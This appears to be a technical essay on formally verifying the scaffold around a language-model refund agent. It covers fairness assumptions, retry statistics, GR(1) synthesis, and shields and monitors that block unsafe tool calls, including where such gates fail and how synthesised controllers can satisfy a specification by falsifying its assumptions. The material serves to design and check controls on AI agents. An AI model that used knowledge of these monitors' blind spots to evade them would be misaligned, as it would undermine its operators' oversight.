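Weak fairness does not guarantee that the ticket closes in the graph that the model checker explored. The language model can close the ticket from ask0 and ask1, but not from look, where the scaffold moves. In the run ask0, look, ask1, look, ask1 and so on, closing is possible infinitely often, but each return to look makes it impossible again. The run is therefore weakly fair, even though the ticket stays open. Strong fairness excludes this run. If the graph treated each round as one step, closing would be possible at every step and weak fairness would suffice. Weak fairness depends on how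 finely the engineer divides the program into steps, which van Glabbeek and Höfner count against it.

For the proof of P4, let the scaffold accept Done only when no refund is awaiting confirmation, and call such a Done valid. The assumption is that, as long as the ticket stays open, the model returns a valid Done infinitely often:

```
G F (the model returns Done and no confirmation is outstanding)
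```

Suppose some run never closes the ticket. With no step limit, that run contains infinitely many model calls. By the assumption, one of them returns a valid Done. The scaffold then closes the ticket, which is a contradiction. One valid Done is enough here, but if customers can reopen tickets, the agent will need more than one.

Both halves of the formula must hold at the same moment. A model could return Done infinitely often, but only while a confirmation is outstanding. Strong fairness of the closing action rules this out if closing is possible infinitely often, which the engineer must prove about the scaffold. If only the model can send confirmations, it may never send one. In that case closing never becomes possible, and the fairness assumption has no effect.

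Nobody can tell from a log that a model has broken a fairness assumption, because even a million lookups in a row could still be followed by a valid Done. Van Glabbeek and Höfner require that every finite run have a fair continuation under any sensible fairness assumption. The assumption is therefore a liveness property, and it gives no deadline. The shop can, however, monitor the claim that the model returns a valid Done within eight calls, because a single ticket can refute it.

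We may still know enough about the system to see that the assumption is false. Suppose the scaffold sends only the last 20 entries of the history to a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. After 20 identical lookups with identical results, the prompt contains only those 20 entries. If the model responds with the same lookup again, the next prompt is the same, and the loop never ends.

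An ordinary model checker can confirm AG EF closed, the formula that a closed ticket always remains reachable. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that, in a finite graph with strong fairness for every transition, the goals certain to be reached are exactly those that remain reachable from every state. Confirming the formula therefore proves P4 for any language model that eventually picks each option that keeps becoming available. Van Glabbeek and Höfner also prove that a system reaches the same goals with probability 1 if each transition has a fixed positive probability.

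### Assuming a minimum chance of success

The word "fixed" matters because a positive chance in every round isn't enough if the chance can shrink. Suppose a model closes the ticket with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. The ticket then stays open forever with probability 1/2.

The engineer needs some δ > 0 such that each try succeeds with probability at least δ, whatever has happened before it. The probability that n tries all fail is then at most (1 − δ)^n. This tends to 0 as n grows, so the agent eventually succeeds with probability 1, after at most 1/δ tries on average. The tries don't have to be independent, but the lower bound δ must hold after every possible history, including one in which a customer has written something to confuse the model.

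What a shop can measure is an average, which may hide tickets with no chance at all. If every try on every ticket succeeds independently with probability 90%, three tries finish 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% of tickets. Now suppose that 2% of tickets fail on every try, perhaps because the order is missing from the database. For the average to stay at 90%, the other 98% must succeed with probability 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918, per try. The share still unfinished after three tries is

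```
0.02 + 0.98 × (1 - 0.918)³ = 0.0205
```

so only about 97.9% finish.

| Try | All tickets alike: success on this try | All tickets alike: finished so far | 2% hopeless: success on this try | 2% hopeless: finished so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 73% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 90% | 99.9% | 23% | 97.9% |

Out of 100,000 tickets, about 2,050 remain unfinished instead of 100, and no number of further tries can finish more than 98%. The first-try success rate is the same in both cases, so the shop has to compare success rates on the second and third tries to tell them apart. *The Retry Tax* (2026) gives a more extreme example, where half the tasks succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%. After one failure, 90% of the remaining tasks are hard ones, so the success rate falls from 50% on the first try to 18% on the second. In recorded runs of one coding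 agent on 500 tasks, a higher retry limit completed more tasks but raised the average cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32.

Real agents can have far more than 2% hopeless tasks. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all four attempts on 138 of 250 tasks and in only some attempts on another 44. Its success rate per attempt must therefore be between 60% and 68%. If each attempt independently had a 60% chance of success, all four would fail on less than 3% of tasks, but the agent failed all four on 27%. Changing the model helped, since Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 of the 68 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved. In *Bank-World* (2026), two agents made eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. One never fully completed 6 of them, and the other never fully completed 8.

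Retries can work slowly even when no task is hopeless. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k tries is 1/(k + 1). After nine tries, 10% remain unsolved, compared with 0.2% if every task had a 50% success rate. Each task eventually succeeds with probability 1, but the average number of tries is infinite because the success rates have no minimum δ. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves more generally that the chance that all k tries fail falls exponentially on each problem, but the average of that chance across problems falls only as a power of k if enough problems have success rates near zero.

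### A convergence theorem for a model and a verifier

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a minimum success rate to a language model that writes code and a verifier that checks it. The process has four stages: generating code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and proving the result with a solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ. The process moves to the next stage after a success and repeats the current one after a failure. This makes it an *absorbing Markov chain*, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state and which ends in a state it can't leave. Here that state is "verified".

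Under the theorem, the process reaches "verified" with probability 1. Each of the four stages takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the whole process takes an average of 4/δ attempts, or eight when δ = 0.5.

This is correct for the Markov chain, but its assumptions are doubtful for a real model. If the code from the first stage contains a bug that violates the specification, no invariant can make the proof succeed. The chain never returns to an earlier stage, so the real success rate at the later stage would be 0 and that stage would repeat forever. If 2% of programs get stuck this way, the probability of finishing is at most 98% and the average number of attempts is infinite.

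To support their choice of δ, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues cite first-attempt success rates between 36% and 88% from earlier work. Most of these are averages over many problems, so they can't establish a minimum for each problem. The paper also reports more than 90,000 simulated trials, which drew the number of attempts at each stage from the distribution that the theorem assumes. All of them reached "verified", and the results closely matched the formula. The simulations used no language model or verifier, so the match confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about real systems.

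The theorem's bound on long runs is also wrong. It states that the probability of needing more than k attempts is at most α(1 − δ)^k, for a constant α that the proof specifies. With δ = 0.5 and k = 20, this is less than 0.00001. The process exceeds 20 attempts whenever the first 20 contain at most three successes, which has probability

```
(1 + 20 + 190 + 1140) / 2^20 = 0.0013
```

or about one run in 780. A correct bound needs an extra factor that grows like k³, because the failures can be distributed over the four stages in many ways. An engineer who used the published bound to set a timeout would cut off far more runs than expected.

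### When safety checks prevent completion

The retry calculation holds only if the checks accept correct answers, but strict checks can reject correct work. An agent that must pass ten checks in a row, with a 90% chance of passing each, finishes only about 35% of the time.

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe failure to complete workflows. The system controls coding agents through a gateway, the only component that may change a task's official record. The gateway accepts a result only if the identifiers of the task, patch, report and current version all match. Three systems had 30 minutes for each of 20 software repairs, and hidden tests checked the patches. An ordinary coding agent produced a correct patch in 14 of 20 runs, an agent with a reviewer in 11 of 19, and LoopSkill in 7 of 19. None of the 19 LoopSkill runs reached the official end of the workflow, including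 the seven with correct patches.

Eight runs failed because reports or patches didn't meet the required format, six while the system was registering tasks and identities, three because a message remained unresolved, and two because of rule violations near the start. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system left too much bookkeeping to the model, which had to copy identifiers and choose the right checksums. They recommend that ordinary code fill in these values while the checks stay as strict as before. Similarly, the refund scaffold should fill in the ticket number itself rather than reject the model's request when the number is wrong.

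The comparison of patches is weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing interim results, and they call it exploratory. LoopSkill did worse than the agent with a reviewer on four tasks and better on none, which could be chance. The result of 0 out of 19 is much clearer, although it concerns one version of one system. The study also didn't measure how many invalid results the gateway would have let through, so it shows the drawbacks of the checks but not their benefit.

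Strict checks don't always have this effect. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan before it acts, and tries to verify the plan in Dafny. One check is that every step before the end allows at least one next step, so the plan can't get stuck. This check alone doesn't rule out endless loops, so a step limit is still useful. The plan may end in success or in a state where the agent stops because it can't continue safely. A monitor then checks every tool call, and when it blocks one, the agent can look up the remaining steps of the plan.

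On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria broke none of its formal rules. It also completed more tasks without a violation than any of the four alternatives, with every model on every benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative. The absence of violations is unsurprising because the monitor blocked calls that broke the same rules used to count violations, and He and colleagues corrected some of those rules while auditing the results.

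The monitor itself did not reduce completion in their tests on airline tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent completed 62% of tasks with or without it, but without it only 38% were free of violations. Soteria did reduce completion on Toolathlon, the hardest benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks with no safeguards, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, all without violations. On the two customer-service benchmarks, Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much per task as an agent without safeguards, because it wrote a new plan at every conversational turn.

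## Can a scaffold be synthesised that succeeds against any model?

A programmer wrote the refund agent's scaffold, and a tool then checked it. *Reactive synthesis* starts from the requirements instead. An algorithm takes a formula in temporal logic and either constructs a program that satisfies it whatever the environment does or shows that no such program exists. If none exists, the shop knows that it has to change the requirement, the scaffold's options or its assumptions about the model.

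### From Church's problem to GR(1)

Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957 for circuits, which receive an endless stream of inputs and must produce an output at every step. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* recounts how Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game. In each round, the environment picks the inputs and the system then picks the outputs. The system wins if the infinite sequence of choices satisfies the specification, and a winning strategy for the system is the program. The specifications were in a logic for which no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time of synthesis.

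Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner returned to the problem in 1989 with specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL). Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues explain in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2011) that two earlier attempts had reduced synthesis to satisfiability, and so ignored that the environment may be an adversary. For example, the formula F closed is satisfiable because some runs close the ticket, but a scaffold can't guarantee it if only the model can close tickets.

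LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which discouraged many people from trying it on anything large. *Generalized Reactivity(1)*, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL that is much cheaper to solve. Its formulas have the form

```
(G F p1 and ... and G F pm)  implies  (G F q1 and ... and G F qn)
```

That is, if every assumption p holds infinitely often, every goal q does too. The algorithm of Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues solves a game with N states in a number of steps proportional to m × n × N², each of which processes whole sets of states. The refund loop has at most 3,636 combinations of variable values, so with one assumption and one goal, m × n × N² is at most about 13 million. In *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem extend the approach to integers and real numbers, which would cover refunds of any size.

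*Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that large reasoning models outperform dedicated synthesis tools. Its prompt instructs the model to return a program if the specification is realizable and a winning strategy for the environment if it isn't, so a checker can test either answer. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) pairs language models with a symbolic verifier because their output isn't guaranteed to be correct. With such a check, the shop could safely use a scaffold that a language model wrote.

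### The refund agent as a game

In the game version of the refund agent, the model proposes an action and the scaffold has three possible answers: allow it, refuse it, or hand the ticket over to a person. To keep the calculation small, let every refund be 50. An open ticket is then in one of four states:

| State | Lookup done? | Paid so far | Next state if the scaffold allows a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
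| s0 | no | 0 | violation (of P2) |
| s1 | yes | 0 | s2 |
| s2 | yes | 50 | s3 |
| s3 | yes | 100 | violation (of P1) |

Allowing a lookup moves the ticket from s0 to s1 and has no effect in the other states. Allowing a reply or refusing an action does not change the state. Allowing Done closes the ticket, and a handover puts it in a person's queue. The states "closed", "queue" and "violation" are final.

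The calculation relies on one operation. The *controllable predecessor* of a set X contains the states from which the scaffold can force the next state to be in X:

```
CPre(X) = all states s such that,
          for every proposal by the model,
          some answer by the scaffold leads from s into X
```

In the refinement calculus, this is the weakest precondition of a havoc followed by an angelic choice.

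P1 and P2 require the scaffold to avoid "violation" forever. The algorithm starts with the set Z0 of all other states and repeatedly removes those from which the scaffold can't be sure of staying in the set:

```
Z(i+1) = Zi and CPre(Zi)
```

When the set stops shrinking, it is the largest set in which the scaffold can stay forever, called a *greatest fixed point*. Here the algorithm removes nothing, because refusing a proposal always leaves an open ticket in its current state. The scaffold can then allow every proposal that leads into the set and refuse only refunds in s0 and s3. The algorithm has derived the same tests for looked_up and the cap that the programmer wrote by hand.

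Synthesis becomes more useful when a mistake takes effect later. Suppose each refund is 40, and in the next round the courier bills the shop 20 for the return label, whatever the scaffold does. The cap of 100 applies to refunds and labels combined. After one refund and its label, the shop has paid 60. A second refund would bring the total to exactly 100, which passes the programmer's test, but the next bill would raise it to 120. The state with 100 paid and a bill outstanding is not itself a violation, so Z0 contains it. Every answer from that state leads to a violation, so Z1 excludes it. The synthesised scaffold therefore refuses the second refund.

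P4 requires every ticket to reach an acceptable end. For this the algorithm starts with the set Y0 of acceptable ends, "closed" and "queue", and adds states from which the scaffold can force the next state into the set:

```
Y(i+1) = Yi or CPre(Yi)
```

The result is a *least fixed point*. With the handover available, Y1 already contains all four open states, so P4 is realizable together with P1 and P2. But the strategy the algorithm finds is to hand over every ticket in the first round, which satisfies the specification and makes the agent useless.

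The shop can avoid this by adding the round number to the state and allowing the handover only in the eighth round. Y1 then adds only the open states of the eighth round, Y2 adds those of the seventh, and so on up to Y8, which adds those of the first. The index at which a state first appears is the largest number of rounds the ticket can still take, so the algorithm has found the ranking function 8 − steps without being given it.

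Without the handover, Y0 contains only "closed". In every open state the model can propose a reply, and neither allowing nor refusing it closes the ticket. The algorithm adds no further states, so P4 is unrealizable. In such cases the environment has a winning strategy, which *INPROVF* (2025), a paper on repairing robot controllers, calls a *counterstrategy*. Here the counterstrategy is to propose a reply forever.

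### Winning by making the assumption false

The engineer can instead add an assumption about the model. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute one automatically from the game graph. Their algorithm first removes as few of the environment's moves as possible and then requires some of the remaining moves to be fair. Finding the smallest set of fair moves is computationally hard, so they compute a set from which no move can be dropped. In the refund game, it is enough to assume that the model keeps returning Done:

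```
(G F the model returns Done)  implies  (G F closed)
```

A closed ticket stays closed, so being closed infinitely often is the same as being closed eventually. The scaffold can win by allowing every Done.

A synthesised scaffold may also be able to satisfy the formula by making the assumption false, like the scaffold that floods its reviewer with requests. Suppose the scaffold also chooses how much of the history to put in the prompt, and that a prompt above the model's length limit always yields Invalid. A scaffold that sends only overlong prompts never receives Done. The assumption is then false, so the formula is true even though the ticket stays open forever. A strategy that closes tickets also satisfies the formula, but the algorithm may return either one.

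The standard GR(1) algorithm explicitly allows this. According to Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, the strategy it produces either visits all the goals again and again or eventually settles into behaviour that keeps some assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

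Real tools produce such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) used slugs, a GR(1) tool, to control a robot in a maze of six cells. The robot had to keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that a second robot would keep visiting the other two. In the strategy slugs found, the first robot moves into a cell that the second one needs and stays there forever.

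*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case in a simulated delivery robot. The specification used a flag to mark a movement as outstanding and assumed that outstanding movements would eventually succeed. The synthesised controller stopped requesting movements while the flag was set, so the movement could never succeed. It cycled through three states forever, placing an item repeatedly without ever finishing the delivery. An agent could fail the same way if its engineer assumed that the model eventually completes every outstanding request but left the scaffold free to stop calling the model.

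### Remedies and their costs

P1 and P2 are easy to protect. GR(1) tools normally use a *strict* reading of the implication, under which the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment satisfies its safety assumptions, even if a liveness assumption fails. So if the only assumption is that the model keeps returning Done, P1 and P2 hold against every model. The strict reading doesn't help with P4, because a scaffold that never closes a ticket breaks no safety guarantee.

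A safety assumption about the model would remove this protection. If the engineer assumed that amounts are always positive, the synthesised scaffold could do anything after the first negative amount, including overpaying. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe a flight-control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, it may stop serving all of them.

To protect P4, the engineer can use only assumptions that the scaffold cannot falsify, which *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls *ensurable*. This requirement resembles Abadi and Lamport's condition on assumptions. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues consider it rather strong. In the refund game, the requirement fails because the scaffold can send overlong prompts, but the engineer can remove that option.

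Majumdar and colleagues change the algorithm instead. They require that after every finite history, the environment can still satisfy its liveness assumptions. This excludes a scaffold that sends only overlong prompts. Like AG EF closed, the requirement concerns what remains possible, so an engineer can't express it as another GR(1) formula. The new algorithm has four nested fixed points instead of the usual three, but the number of steps still grows only with the square of the number of states.

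Conner and colleagues keep the standard algorithm and check its input and output. Before synthesis, they replace the system's goal with an impossible one and remove its other obligations. If the system can still win, it must be able to make an assumption false. After synthesis, an auditor searches the finished strategy for cycles with no path to the goal. The search takes time linear in the size of the strategy, and the largest strategy in their tests had 677 states. If the auditor finds no such cycle, the goal always remains reachable, but some runs may still never reach it.

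Other methods synthesise strategies for the system and the environment together. These don't suit an agent whose model comes from another company, because the shop can't install a strategy in that model. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues conclude that every approach they surveyed falls short in at least one respect, such as cooperating with the environment or behaving well after an assumption has failed.

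One method in their survey does fit the refund agent. The controller tracks whether the environment is following the counterstrategy and, if it is, alerts a human operator before a failure can occur. The scaffold could hand a ticket to staff after several replies in a row and otherwise let the model continue. If the shop has enough staff to handle the queue, this is better than any assumption about the model, because P4 then holds whatever the model returns.

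### Shields

Synthesis can also produce a component that corrects another component's choices. This idea is well established in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a program has to explore by trying new actions, some of which may be dangerous. A *shield* monitors the program's actions and overrides only those that would lead to a violation. The rule that allows every proposal leading into the greatest fixed point is a shield for P1 and P2.

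*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) computes shields from temporal-logic specifications. The shields don't depend on the learner's internals, so the same shield works with any learner, just as a proof with havoc holds for any language model. Shielding also improved learning in most of the paper's experiments. Its main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate description of the environment that determines which actions are unsafe.

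Few shields for language-model agents come from solving a game. *ShieldAgent* (2025) uses a language-model agent to check actions against safety policies by logical reasoning. *AgentSpec* (2025) enforces rules that people write or language models generate. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does solve a game. It takes a method that *Follow the STARs* (2025) uses to shield learned policies and adapts it for agents that must follow a company manual, for example when booking business trips.

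In MENTOR, language models translate the manual into LTL formulas and constraints on the arguments of tool calls. An algorithm then turns the formulas into a game and marks, for each state, which calls are unsafe and which make progress. At run time, the shield blocks unsafe calls and suggests a useful one, such as checking the distance before booking a flight. If the shield can access the model's token probabilities, it can also mask unsafe calls and make useful ones more likely.

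Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five of five runs. On 44 airline tasks, the shield raised this rate from 34% to 61% with GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% with Claude Haiku 4.5. On 57 retail tasks, the rate rose from 21% to 40% with GPT-5.4 mini but only from 23% to 26% with Haiku. With so few tasks, the smaller gains could be due to chance. Guards that only blocked calls often did worse than MENTOR, because agents kept repeating the blocked call.

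MENTOR's guarantee is weaker than the one in the refund game because the language model plays on the system's side, against the tools. A call counts as safe if a correct continuation still exists, but the model has to choose it. An arbitrary model can ignore every suggestion until it reaches the limit on calls, so MENTOR guarantees only that it blocks unsafe calls. Even that depends on a correct translation of the manual and on a second language model, which turns the task description and free-text tool results into facts for the shield.

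Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a similar limit applies to any gate that acts before each tool call and never alters a compliant run. Such a gate can enforce only safety policies, and only those whose violations it can recognise from the history. It can't enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because the confirmation may never come if the gate allows the payment, and blocking the payment would alter a run in which the confirmation would have come. The refund scaffold can still meet this requirement by sending the confirmation itself when the steps run out, but then it does more than a gate.

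### What the scaffold can't see

In the refund game, the scaffold can always observe the current state. Suppose instead that confirmations from the payment service can get lost, so the scaffold may have no record of whether an attempted refund sent the money. Finkbeiner describes a construction by Reif for such games. It replaces each state with the set of states consistent with the scaffold's observations, and an answer must be safe in every state of the set.

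After a lookup and one uncertain refund of 50, the set is {s1, s2}. After a second such refund, it is {s1, s2, s3}. A third would cause a violation if the state were s3, so the scaffold must refuse it, even though the shop may have paid nothing. The synthesised scaffold counts every attempt as a payment, as a programmer does by raising `spent` before the money leaves.

This construction can require a lot of computation, because a game with n states has 2^n − 1 non-empty sets of states. That is only 15 for the four open states, but for 3,636 states the number has more than 1,000 digits, although many of the sets may be unreachable. Finkbeiner notes that the complexity class of LTL synthesis doesn't change, because the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete even when the system sees everything.

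If the scaffold never receives the information it needs, synthesis can produce only a very cautious program. For example, a scaffold that can't tell whether the goods arrived damaged is guaranteed to follow the refund policy only if it refuses every refund or hands the ticket over.

Pnueli and Rosner proved that synthesis can be undecidable even for two independent processes, when each receives its own inputs from the environment. Two scaffolds that talk to different customers and can't share what they learn fit this pattern, so no algorithm can synthesise such pairs in general. If one scaffold handles both conversations, the problem is again a game between a single system and its environment, which an algorithm can solve when the number of states is finite.
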